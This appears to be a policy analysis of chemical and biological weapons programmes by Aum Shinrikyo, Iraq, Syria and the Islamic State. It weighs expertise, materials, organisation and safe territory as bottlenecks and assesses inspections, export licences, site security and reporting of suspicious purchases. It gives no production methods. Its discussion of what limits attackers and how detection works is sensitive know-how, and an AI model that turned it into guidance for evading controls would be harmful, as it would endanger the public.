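Aum spread its money and people over many projects. Besides chemical and biological weapons, it wanted conventional arms, a laser gun, a nuclear device and a machine for causing earthquakes. Several members went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on causing earthquakes. Aum set up its own production line for Kalashnikov rifles, although Zanders thinks it could have bought them on the black market in Russia, where it had a large following. It also bought a remote Australian sheep station for about $400,000, apparently because it wanted uranium, and sold it a year later for $237,000.

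Each project then created further demands. Rifles, for example, required training, which meant recruiting instructors. Zanders nevertheless doesn't see the spread as a simple blunder, since Aum meant to overthrow the Japanese government and rule in its place. Chemical weapons might cause panic, but they couldn't achieve that alone, and a large release on its own would provoke a police crackdown, as eventually happened. The ambition that led Aum to start a chemical programme also left that programme short of resources.

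Secrecy also hindered the weapons work. Leaders kept it secret even inside the cult and chose people for it partly for their devotion. Bleek adds that ordinary members probably staffed the weapons facilities without always knowing what they were for. In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. According to one key member, the cult took this to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. The police knew nothing about the weapons, and the biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. The fraud arrests probably delayed Aum more than the Australian customs seizure did.

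Although scientists designed the installations, relatively unskilled followers ran and maintained them. Zanders says this contributed to accidents and leaks.

The people who developed the agents also had to develop the means of using them and carry out the attacks. They had little experience of planning operations, and Zanders blames this inexperience for many of the mistakes. Bleek's account suggests why the cult might have accepted the arrangement. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle committed the serious crimes in person, and shared guilt made it hard for any of them to leave.

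Zanders also suspects rivalry between the cult's departments, which may have lobbied Asahara for chances to show what their weapons could do. Aum used nerve agents in attempts to murder single opponents, which Zanders calls technological overkill. Press coverage of the 1990–91 Gulf War, which dwelt on the effects of sarin, VX and anthrax, influenced the choice of agents, another sign that public discussion can shape what such groups want.

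### Whether skill was the limit

Aum seemed to lack little except skill. Refused sales and seized chemicals didn't prevent it from producing sarin. The cult also had explicit knowledge, since Zanders reports that it obtained production plans for sarin from Russia. But its plant had accidents, and its product was well below military quality. Zanders concludes that "high technical hurdles" limited the range and quality of the agents and that military-grade agents are therefore unlikely to be the main terrorist threat.

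This is roughly what we would expect if Aum lacked tacit knowledge. Collins's communal type, which people learn from colleagues, seems the most relevant. Aum's scientists were mostly young recruits, and a secret group can't send its staff to work alongside veterans of a state programme. Zanders finds it remarkable that the cult showed so little interest in Soviet agents, given its large Russian operation and the common belief that anyone could buy weapons expertise in Russia. Perhaps that expertise was harder to buy than people supposed.

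But the claim that materials were easy to obtain holds only for that time and place. Aum bought its supplies before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, in a country that had not yet made producing chemical weapons a crime. It also had a billion dollars. A group with a million dollars would still have been well funded by most standards, but it couldn't have absorbed the same setbacks. Aum's experience shows that materials were not its bottleneck, but gives little reason to think the same is true of other groups.

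### Whether organisation was the limit

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of Aum based on extensive interviews with key members, some of them in prison and on death row. He takes a more relaxed view of the skill that chemistry requires. At the study's launch, he said of chemical weapons that "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, also judged that non-state groups are capable of making chemical and biological agents, and treated the control of materials and the control of know-how as issues that the case raises together.

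Bleek reports that Aum made small quantities of several other chemical warfare agents as well as larger quantities of sarin. If a handful of trained people with no background in a state programme managed that, the group knew enough chemistry to make agents, and something else must explain its poor results.

There is plenty of evidence that Aum's failures stemmed from how the cult was run. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied its nuclear and chemical work as an engineering problem, blame "unchecked fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints, and a capricious leadership". Some failures had nothing to do with technical difficulty, such as not waking up on time for an attack. In a clearer example from the biological programme, Aum tested one of its products on mice, saw no ill effects, and still released large volumes of it around Tokyo.

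The two explanations are hard to separate because they describe many of the same events. The leaks at the plant, for example, are evidence for skill as the limit because the operators lacked it, but also for organisation because leaders who valued devotion and feared disclosure had put unskilled people there. Somebody in Aum knew the chemistry, but the people doing much of the daily work did not. An analyst could therefore defend a high or a low know-how value in the chain model, depending on whose know-how it was meant to measure.

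Whether Aum lacked expertise or was badly run still matters for finding the bottleneck. Better expertise should have raised its chances considerably if it lacked expertise, but much less if it was badly run, because leaders who disregarded their own test results would probably have disregarded good advice too.

The organisational explanation fits the record of the chemical programme better at small scale, where the trained chemists did the work themselves and got results. It is less clear that it explains the problems with making larger amounts, because running a plant day after day takes practical skill that those chemists may also have lacked. Zanders is fairly confident that the main technical problems came from divided effort, but Aum's experience can't show how the same chemists would have done in a sensible organisation.

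### The biological programme as a comparison

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) examines why the cult's attempts to use biological agents failed despite its "impressive resources" and dedicated personnel. The cult seriously pursued two agents, the toxin that causes botulism and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Between 1990 and 1993, it released what it had made at sites including the area near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. The releases seem to have harmed nothing, apart from some birds and pets that may have died near one cult building. Several members accidentally inhaled the material and did not become ill.

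The contrast with sarin is useful because one leader ran both programmes, with the same money, secrecy and taste for fantasy. Bad organisation alone therefore can't easily explain why only the sarin programme killed people. The difference must lie in the work itself or in the people assigned to it.

Danzig told reporters that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", unlike following a recipe. Bleek similarly says that the case highlights the specialised, tacit knowledge needed to isolate and sustain living organisms, "somewhat in contrast" to chemical weapons work. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's study and relies on it heavily, so their agreement should count as little more than one opinion.

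Aum's staffing partly supports them. The head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work on viruses, but Bleek says this person had no tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. That made the head an expert by ordinary standards but only a sub-expert for this task. It also complicates the comparison with the chemical programme, whose staff may simply have had more suitable training. Different recruits might have reversed the result.

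Aum may also have lacked the right materials. Bleek thinks both failures most likely happened because the cult never had a harmful organism. It chose not to order from legitimate culture collections, presumably because it feared that police could trace the order after an attack. If so, fear of discovery kept the cult from getting its most important ingredient, even though it had a billion dollars. Skill is also relevant, since a better microbiologist might have noticed that the organism was harmless. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that any one of several obstacles might have been enough to cause it, so we can't attribute the outcome to a lack of tacit knowledge alone.

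Biology isn't always harder than chemistry for attackers. In 1984 another cult, the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella to keep local people from voting. By Zanders's account, 751 people fell ill. The person in charge was a qualified nurse, who could grow a common pathogen but could not have set up a sophisticated weapons programme. The group wanted to incapacitate people, not kill them, and it stopped when it saw that the plot would not change the election. Aum attempted something much more demanding, and the difference in difficulty between biology and chemistry probably depends on how much damage a group wants to do.

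According to Bleek, the cult's leader, Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to get groups like Aum to waste their time.

### How far one cult can be generalised

The common argument that other groups will do worse than Aum, because Aum had limited success despite its advantages, assumes that those groups are no better than Aum at anything that matters. Zanders makes a version of this argument, noting that few terrorist organisations will ever match the cult's material base and that its difficulties are therefore significant for judging the threat. Other groups will almost certainly have less money, but many will also be less deluded, or have one plan instead of many.

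Suppose, as an invented example, that Aum had a 0.9 chance of obtaining the materials but only a 0.3 chance of using its know-how well, because it was so badly run. The product is 0.27. A poorer but better-run group with a 0.3 chance of obtaining the materials and a 0.9 chance of using its know-how well would have the same product. Bleek likewise warns that Aum's struggles had as much to do with its bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept.

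There is some reason to expect the bungling to recur, though. Zanders argues that only a vertically organised, ideologically uniform group could run large-scale production in secret, and that religious sects are the most obvious example. Such groups tend to have an unquestioned leader, and they may well choose people for loyalty and hide bad news. If so, the qualities that let a group attempt such a programme also make the group likely to run it badly. This is plausible, but it rests on very few examples, and Zanders admits not knowing whether a cult like Aum could arise outside Japan.

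The chance of success per attempt also doesn't account for Aum's persistence. The group kept going after repeated failures and moved to chemical weapons when its biological ones didn't work. It could do so because nobody stopped it. If the police had successfully pursued the Sakamoto murders in 1989, the same people with the same skills would probably not have lasted long enough to make sarin. Bleek therefore recommends a firm response to early and smaller crimes, which doesn't require the police to understand chemistry.

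Aum showed that a group without a government behind it can make a nerve agent and kill people with it. But one case is a poor guide to how often this will happen, particularly since Aum has been studied so much because it got further than other groups.

Aum is an even less useful guide to small cells and lone individuals. Zanders accepted that they might produce small amounts of an agent, but expected these to be useful for attacking particular people, not crowds. They lack Aum's billion dollars and recruiting drive, but they also lack its rival departments, unwitting staff and plan to take over Japan, so most of what went wrong at Aum does not apply to them.

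## Compare state programmes and the Islamic State

Aum had to hide its programme from police who could have shut it down whenever they chose to investigate. A government faces no such threat at home, and for the most part neither did the Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled a large part of Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. If the need to hide spoiled Aum's programme, people who didn't have to hide should have done much better. Iraq's government did far better than Aum, while the Islamic State did better in some ways and worse in others.

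### Iraq before 1991

UN inspectors pieced together Iraq's chemical programme from documents, interviews and suppliers' records. The UN's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) begins in 1971, when the army's Chemical Corps set up a small laboratory near Baghdad to gain practical experience. An institute under the security services took over the laboratory in 1974 and started building production plants a year later, but construction stopped when the institute closed in 1978. The large programme began in 1981, when Iraq was at war with Iran and facing defeat. By the end of 1984 it had produced hundreds of tons of warfare agents, though Iraqi chemists had already had several years of practice before it began.

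Iraq bought most of the materials for its chemical weapons. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNMOVIC, the commission that took over the UN inspections in 1999, counts more than 200 foreign suppliers of critical technology, equipment or materials to the chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 95% of the precursors came from abroad. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not as weapons plants, and some suppliers did not know what their goods were for. Oil revenue made Iraq look like a reliable customer, and it could place orders as a government, which even Aum could not do. No international controls covered this trade until the mid-1980s.

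Iraq also imported much of its know-how. A core of officers who later led the chemical programme trained abroad in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the government expanded foreign training sharply after that. Weapons work offered young scientists status, further study abroad and exemption from regular military service during the war. UNMOVIC counted more than 2,000 managers, scientists, engineers and technicians who worked directly on the chemical, biological and missile programmes.

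The UN overview adds that Iraq mostly copied known foreign methods, which its staff learned from open publications, patents, conferences and foreign institutions. They then used laboratory work to fill in what those sources omitted. Published knowledge therefore gave Iraq a starting point, but production also required years of practice, which Iraq was able to sustain.

Even with practice, Iraq couldn't make chemical weapons good enough to store as a reserve during its war with Iran. Aum had broadly the same problem, but it mattered less to Iraq, whose army used the weapons as they were made. Iraq's own assessment, which it gave to inspectors, was that the weapons significantly affected the outcome of the war, and nobody could claim a similar effect for Aum's.

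Other governments adopted export controls from 1984, which caused shortages in Iraq late in the decade. Iraq kept buying through more roundabout and expensive means, and after 1988 it began projects to make critical precursors itself. The 1991 war interrupted them. Between 1991 and 1994 Iraq destroyed about 22,000 filled munitions under UN supervision, and inspectors then monitored its industry. According to the overview, this monitoring assured the world that production had ended and deterred Iraq from resuming it. Most of the trained staff presumably still had their know-how, but they produced no more weapons without supplies or the freedom to use them.

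### Syria's chlorine

The National Academies cite an estimate by Caves and Carus (2021) that over 90% of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war involved toxic industrial chemicals, mainly chlorine. Nearly all the attackers were soldiers of a state that had nerve agents, so this figure isn't evidence of what attackers do when they can't make a warfare agent. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Luetkefend, 2019) counts at least 336 attacks and attributes about 98% of them to Bashar al-Assad's government, which leaves roughly seven for the Islamic State. The government's improvised chlorine munitions account for at least 89% of the total. By May 2020, Schneider and Luetkefend's institute, the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, considered 349 of 519 reported attacks at least credibly substantiated.

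About 90% of the attacks that Schneider and Luetkefend confirmed came after August 2013, when a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn. According to NTI's *Syria Chemical Overview*, it declared large stocks of mustard agent, sarin and VX, and all of the declared stock had been destroyed by January 2016. One explanation for the use of chlorine is that warfare agents had become scarce, while a government could still legally hold chlorine as an ordinary commodity.

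Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though. SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017) reports that a joint UN and OPCW panel found the government responsible for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria had told the OPCW in 2013 that its chemical weapons were at 26 locations, but Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in May 2026. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). It is unclear how many of these weapons still worked in 2017, but the government evidently kept some ability to use sarin, and it used chlorine far more often. Chlorine was probably cheaper and may have seemed less likely to provoke outside retaliation.

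Syria's army therefore used an industrial chemical at least partly by choice, which the incident databases do not rule out. An analyst who knew only which chemical the army usually used would have badly underestimated its chemists' skill.

The treaty removed most of the known stock but did not stop the attacks. Inspectors gained access to the hidden remainder only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Ahmad al-Sharaa's new government had pledged to help the OPCW settle the outstanding questions. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014.

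### The Islamic State in Mosul

The Islamic State's history allows a comparison that neither state offers, because much the same movement pursued chemical weapons both with and without territory. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) traces the interest to the Jordanian jihadist Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who was pursuing such weapons by 1999. The results were poor for the next fourteen years. American-led forces captured a site in 2003 and found a laboratory linked to al-Zarqawi in 2004, and Jordan stopped a large plot in Amman that same year. Chlorine bombings in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 were no deadlier than the explosives alone would have been, and they ended after the arrest of a leading figure. In June 2013 Iraqi forces broke up a cell of five men with three makeshift laboratories.

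A year later the Islamic State took Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. At first it used industrial chemicals from captured stocks. By July 2015 it was making mustard agent and firing it in military munitions, which Strack believes no non-state group had done before. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a summary by the UN team that investigated the group's crimes, describes how the group seized the University of Mosul and gave its laboratories, equipment and stores to the group's scientists. The group's top leaders authorised chemical attacks and paid rewards to the units that carried them out. In March 2016 the group attacked the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu with mustard agent. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment.

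How often the group used these weapons is uncertain. Strack's dataset contains 76 attacks in Iraq and Syria, but it draws on local news and social media, and many of the reports lack independent verification. UNITAD counts Taza Khurmatu and at least 12 other possible attacks in Iraq. For Syria, Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* cites five attacks documented by the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Together, those two counts give at least 18 attacks, while the National Academies, using POICN, count 31 uses. International attributions are fewer but firmer. The joint UN and OPCW panel blamed the group for a mustard attack at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. In its fourth report, an OPCW investigation team (OPCW (2024)) found reasonable grounds to believe that the group had also used mustard agent at Marea a year earlier.

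Analysts disagree about how good the group's experts were. UN investigators called the programme sophisticated, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Strack is more sceptical. The staff included foreigners with technical training and people who had done similar work for earlier jihadist groups. Some had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's programme, but Strack found no confirmation that any had been senior there and thinks their importance is sometimes overstated. The group isn't known to have made sarin or any other nerve agent. Nicolò Miotto's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (European Leadership Network, 2024) concludes that low expertise was the programme's main limitation.

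This is plausible, but the absence of nerve agents is weaker evidence than it seems. Strack also sees no sign that the group obtained anything beyond rudimentary precursors, so a shortage of materials would explain the same gap. A lack of time could also explain it. Iraq's chemists had worked in a laboratory for years before mass production began, whereas the Islamic State held Mosul for three years, much of it under air attack. The group may also have been satisfied with the weapons it had, since according to Strack the value of its chemical attacks lay in harassing and frightening enemy troops.

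The Islamic State's programme shrank before it ended. In February 2016 American special forces captured one of its leading figures, whose interrogation led directly to air strikes on its people and sites. Iraqi forces cut Mosul off late that year, and the group's last recorded chemical attack in Syria was in January 2017, which suggests that its Syrian units had depended on Mosul for supplies. Strack found no recorded chemical attack by the group anywhere between June 2017, when it lost the city, and October, when the article went to press. The experts had probably left for Syria before the city was cut off. Strack judges that the group still had the expertise to make small batches of chemical agents, though perhaps not the equipment or ingredients.

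| Case | Materials | Expertise | Safe territory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1971–1991 | Mostly imported; shortages in the late 1980s | Training abroad, then years of practice | The whole country, until the 1991 war | Thousands of tons of agent, often of poor quality; destruction under UN supervision |
| Syria, 2012–2024 | Declared warfare agents destroyed, others hidden; chlorine plentiful | A state programme with nerve agents | The areas the government held | Hundreds of attacks, mostly with chlorine; hidden weapons found after Assad fell |
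| Islamic State, 2014–2017 | Captured laboratories and industrial stocks | Mixed recruits, probably few senior veterans | Mosul and the surrounding region | Mustard agent but no known nerve agent; attacks stopped after the loss of Mosul |

### What safe territory changes

Safe territory, meaning land where an organisation can work without fear of arrest, probably affects most links in the chain at once. It can include factories and laboratories, which help with materials. It lets specialists gather, divide the work and learn from mistakes, which builds tacit knowledge, and it nearly removes the need to hide. In an invented example, a group without territory has a 0.2 chance of obtaining the materials, 0.3 of having the know-how, 0.3 of staying concealed and 0.5 of delivering the agent. The product is 0.009. If territory raises the first three to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.162, or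 18 times as high. Better materials alone would have tripled the group's chances, and better know-how alone would have doubled them, so explaining the increase only by captured laboratories or only by recruited scientists would miss most of it.

*Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021), a master's thesis comparing the Islamic State and Aum, reaches a similar view. It quotes Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, who wrote that groups which developed toxic weapons had typically enjoyed "a permissive environment that provided time and space for experimentation". Lucey concludes that more safe haven makes a chemical weapons effort more likely, as does an ability to change technical approach. But both groups made a warfare agent, so the comparison can't show how many groups had a haven, wanted such weapons and failed to make them. The idea is also hard to refute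 if Aum counts as having had a haven, since it governed no land and the police merely left it alone.

The National Academies' figures allow a rough check on a larger set. The Islamic State, the Taliban, the Khmer Rouge and the Tamil Tigers were all insurgents who held territory at some point. Together they account for 90 of POICN's roughly 400 chemical incidents, and 71 of those 90 (79%) got as far as use, compared with about 42% of the rest. That fits the claim, but the figures don't show whether a group held land at the time of each incident, and abandoned plots are probably even more likely to go unrecorded in a war zone. Al-Qaeda, which had camps in Afghanistan until 2001, appears in 16 incidents but isn't on the list of groups with the most uses, which includes groups with only two.

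Controlling territory seems to help more with materials than with know-how. The Islamic State had industrial chemicals almost as soon as it held land, but needed about a year to produce mustard agent. Iraq could buy ingredients in bulk years before it could make a product fit to store. In both cases skill improved more slowly than supply, and it may have limited what each programme could make. But territory only helps with the materials it contains. Iraq controlled its whole country and still ran short when foreign suppliers stopped selling.

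Holding land also exposes a programme to armies. Air strikes and a siege disrupted the Islamic State's chemical work, much as police would have disrupted a hidden cell's. Strack thinks the group gave up the work partly because protecting it took more and more resources, and partly because armed drones carrying ordinary explosives had begun to cause much the same fear more cheaply. The loss of laboratories therefore doesn't fully explain why the attacks ended, because the group also had less reason to rebuild them.

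The Islamic State achieved little with chemicals outside its territory. UNITAD reports that Iraqi authorities may have stopped four attempted attacks in Baghdad between June and August 2016, while the group was still using mustard agent elsewhere. In the Sydney plot of 2017, a controller in Syria sent two brothers instructions for a device to release a toxic gas. The brothers obtained some of the ingredients, but Australian police said they were a long way from a working device when they were arrested. The instructions had reached them easily, but they still had to find the rest of the materials and learn by doing, in a city where the police were looking for them.

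## Weigh what controls on materials achieve

Iraq's shortages in the late 1980s and the Sydney plotters' missing ingredients both suggest that a lack of materials can hold a project back, but they don't show how much of this effect is due to controls. Several kinds of control operate at once, and each affects some attackers much more than others.

| Control | How it works | Whom it mainly stops or exposes |
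|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Governments declare listed chemicals and OPCW inspectors check the plants | States |
| Export licences | Sellers need permission to ship listed goods abroad | States, and groups that buy abroad |
| Criminal law | Police can arrest people for making or holding chemical weapons | Organised groups and individuals |
| Site security | Companies guard dangerous chemicals and check who can reach them | Thieves, intruders and some employees |
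| Reports of suspicious purchases | Sellers alert the authorities to odd orders | Organised groups and individuals |

A government can ignore its own criminal law, and a lone individual has little to fear from international inspectors, so none of these measures would do much without the others.

### Inspections and who pays for them

Inspections are meant to make it risky for a government to hide weapons production inside an ordinary chemical industry. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), the organisation planned 200 industry inspections that year. Its target is 241 a year, which it missed after the pandemic and expects to reach again in 2027.

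Inspectors start from what a government has declared, so a false declaration makes their work much harder. The OPCW had long reported that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but inspectors could investigate properly only after Assad fell. By November 2025 they had visited 19 sites, 15 of them only suspected, and had enough information to conclude that Syria should have declared at least two more locations. Inspections therefore revealed Syria's deception but did not end it. Monitoring in Iraq after the 1991 war did keep production from resuming, but those inspectors had much wider powers over a defeated government.

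The OPCW is now short of money for this work. In October 2025, late payments by member states forced it to spend its entire reserve fund, which covers about five weeks of operations at best. A year later, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. In November, Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that operations would pause in December.

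The destruction of Syria's remaining weapons may also have to pause. Syria's government says it can't afford to do the work itself, and the OPCW's regular budget was never going to cover most of the OPCW's own costs there, so the work depends on voluntary contributions as well as members' dues.

A few months without routine inspections would probably make little difference to terrorists. The leftover Syrian weapons are a bigger worry, because someone who obtained a working one would need neither the precursors nor the skill to make an agent. Some may no longer work, but destroying them removes the need to find out which ones do.

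### Export licences

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among governments, is the main body that coordinates export controls on chemicals. According to the group's *History*, a UN team found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had obtained some of the materials through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but their rules differed, and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed that the countries align their rules, and the group began work in 1985.

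The Australia Group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. Members agree on common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, but each government decides whether to grant a licence. The group publishes the lists, and many non-member countries use them too. According to the Australia Group (2026), Albania and Montenegro formally committed themselves to its rules in 2025 without becoming members, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. The members argue that licensing helps legitimate trade, because a government that trusts its controls can approve sales that it might otherwise block.

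The controls are meant to limit the supply of equipment, technologies and knowledge as well as chemicals and biological agents, both to countries and to groups outside government, according to Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. At their June 2026 meeting, the group's members discussed controls on "intangible" transfers, meaning technical knowledge that people pass on through means such as email or training. Iraq sent its future weapons officers to study abroad, and such controls might catch that kind of transfer. They would be much harder to apply to knowledge that is already public.

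The best evidence on cost and delay comes from Iraq, where export controls raised the programme's costs but didn't stop it in the few years before the 1991 war. The Iraqi case may understate the effect of controls on other buyers, because we know most about programmes such as Iraq's and Aum's, which could afford the extra cost. A poorer group that met the same obstacles might have given up early and left no record.

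Licensing can also help with groups that no government is watching. The American company that became suspicious of Aum's order contacted the licensing authorities, which it might not have done if nobody had been responsible for such sales. But a licence applies only when goods cross a border, so domestic controls matter more for an attacker who never buys abroad.

### Criminal law

The Convention requires its 193 members to make chemical weapons a crime at home. In November 2025 the OPCW counted 131 with comprehensive laws, three more than a year earlier. The other 62 had partial laws or none.

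Japan acted quickly after the subway attack, enacting two laws within five weeks. One banned chemical weapons and regulated certain chemicals, as the Convention requires. The other made it a crime to produce, possess or release sarin and similar substances. Japan ratified the Convention that September. A 1999 law allowed the authorities to monitor and inspect groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder, which in practice meant Aum and its successors.

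The 1995 laws would have let police arrest Aum's chemists for their work alone, before anyone was hurt. It is less certain that police would have done so, since even the Sakamoto murders led to no arrests at the time. A ban on sarin wouldn't have made police less reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. The 1999 law went further by having the authorities watch a particular kind of group even when they didn't suspect a new crime.

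The other controls also depend on criminal law for much of their effect. A seller's warning is of limited use if the buyer has broken no law, but where preparation is a crime, police can use it to get a search warrant or make an arrest.

### Site security in the United States

Thieves, intruders and employees can get chemicals without buying them, so some governments regulate security at the sites that hold them. The United States did this from 2007 through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the programme. Of roughly 45,000 sites that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, the government classed about 3,200 (7%) as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations they held. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards,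 and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. From 2015 the government also checked people with access to sensitive areas against its terrorist watchlist.

The legal authority for this programme expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but, as Axios (2023) reported, Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the deadline. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer require companies to report their chemicals, accept inspections or carry out their security plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*. In late August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security wrote to the GAO that CISA still had no legal framework for the programme. Companies now decide for themselves how much security they need.

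CISA still offers voluntary help, but its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and it has stopped most on-site assessments. The agency finished a draft assessment of risks to the chemical industry in February 2025, but the draft is on hold while the administration reviews the policy that called for it. The last completed risk assessment dates from 2015.

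The GAO interviewed six chemical companies, three trade associations and an industry council, and all of them, along with CISA's own officials, called the loss of the watchlist checks the most significant challenge since the programme ended. The GAO doesn't treat such a small group as representative, but notably, regulated companies wanted a requirement back. They can't run the checks themselves because only the government can search the watchlist. The GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary checks, but the department disagreed, arguing in part that the old legal framework is gone.

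The checks covered about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist, or one in roughly 38,000. They cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or some $300,000 for each match. Companies' own costs would raise that figure. The money would have been well spent if even one of the 13 had been planning to use a dangerous chemical, but being on a watchlist is not evidence of a plot. The count also leaves out people who never applied for a job because they expected a check. The checks would also have missed most of the insiders in Binder's study of the deadliest individual poisoners, because their motives were criminal and they presumably had no links to terrorism.

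The programme's end after 16 years has provided little evidence of what it achieved. CISA did not assess the effects, and it no longer keeps the inspection data in a form that the GAO considered reliable. START's public data include no chemical attacks in the United States in the 17 months between the end of the programme and December 2024, but they include none in the two years before it ended either. If, for illustration, losing the programme had doubled the rate from one attack every ten years to one every five, there would still be about a 75% chance of seeing no attack in 17 months. The lack of attacks is therefore consistent with the programme having had no effect and with it having halved the risk.

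Attacks on the sites themselves are also uncommon. Kosal (2007), whom the National Academies cite, found reports of only 21 attacks on chemical facilities in about forty years. The argument for guarding these facilities rests mostly on how bad a successful attack could be, which is reasonable but hard to test because no such attack is on record.

### What lists can't cover

Critics of controls point out that no list can include every toxic chemical, and that industry uses some of them in enormous quantities worldwide. The incident record supports the critics. Most recorded perpetrators obtained an agent of some kind, so controls have failed if they were supposed to prevent people from getting any poison at all.

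It would be very hard to fix this by making the lists longer. Every added chemical brings more legitimate users under the rules, and spreading 200 inspections a year over more plants means fewer visits to each. The American programme avoided part of the problem by concentrating on the sites that held the most dangerous amounts, whether or not armies had ever used the chemical. This approach does more to prevent a very large release than a small poisoning.

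If controls make warfare agents hard to produce, they can reduce expected harm even if attackers switch to industrial chemicals. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, whereas the Islamic State, active two decades later, isn't known to have made any nerve agent. Controls on precursors could explain the difference, but so could a lack of skill or time.

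The objection also applies more to inspections and export licences, which rely heavily on lists, than to criminal law under the Convention, because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon depends on what the holder intends. Sellers, too, can be suspicious of an order for something that isn't on any list.

### Purchases as a chance of detection

Some governments require sellers to report suspicious orders. Since 2021, European Union rules have given sellers 24 hours to report suspicious transactions in chemicals that can be used to make explosives, and British law puts a similar duty on sellers of certain poisons. Most experience with this kind of reporting comes from bomb plots. In 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from a student in Texas, Khalid Aldawsari, and a freight company also raised concerns with the authorities. Aldawsari, who later received a life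 sentence, was planning a bombing and already had some of the ingredients. His order exposed the plot, even though getting materials had not been the hardest part of it up to then.

The chain model shows why this can happen. An invented group might have a 0.9 chance of obtaining the materials, 0.2 of having good enough know-how, 0.8 of staying concealed and 0.5 of delivering the agent. Its chance of success is the product of these, 0.072, and know-how is by far the lowest value. If sellers' reports cut the chance of staying concealed from 0.8 to 0.4, the group's chance of obtaining the materials stays at 0.9, but its chance of success falls by half, to 0.036. Halving the know-how value would have the same effect, but governments have few ways to remove knowledge that people already have.

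Buying materials is easier to detect than learning chemistry, because an order involves a seller, often a carrier and sometimes a customs officer, any of whom may notice that something is wrong. Reading about chemistry usually goes unseen, and the reader looks like any other student.

A lack of skill also makes a group more likely to be noticed. A group that ruins its first batch has to buy more materials, and each round of buying is another chance for someone to notice. If each round carries a 0.2 chance of discovery, a group that needs only one has a 0.8 chance of escaping notice, while a group that needs four has a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Know-how and materials are therefore connected obstacles, because better know-how would let a group make fewer mistakes and attract less attention even if every control on materials stayed the same.

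In the weakest-link model, however, the same reports would achieve nothing, because the lowest of the group's four values is know-how, at 0.2, and it remains the lowest when concealment falls to 0.4. That model fits a world in which the groups with the best chemists are also the most careful buyers, so police catch only people who would have failed anyway. Reports of suspicious purchases are valuable to the extent that some capable groups are careless, as Aum was. It made sarin but also lost chemicals to Australian customs officers.

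False alarms are the main drawback of having sellers report suspicious orders. Suppose that sellers handle a million orders a year, that ten of them come from plotters, and that sellers report half of those ten and one in a thousand of the rest. The police would receive about 1,005 reports, of which five would be about plotters. They can cope with one real case in 200 if a telephone call is enough to clear most of the false alarms, but not if each report needs a full investigation. A seller who knows the regular customers can clear many false alarms without involving the police.

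Somebody also has to link the reports. Before the subway attack, authorities in the United States, Australia and Japan had each received a warning about Aum, but nobody connected the warnings in time.

Being traceable can also deter people who are never caught, as it may have deterred Aum from ordering bacteria from legitimate collections.

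## Judge what AI changes

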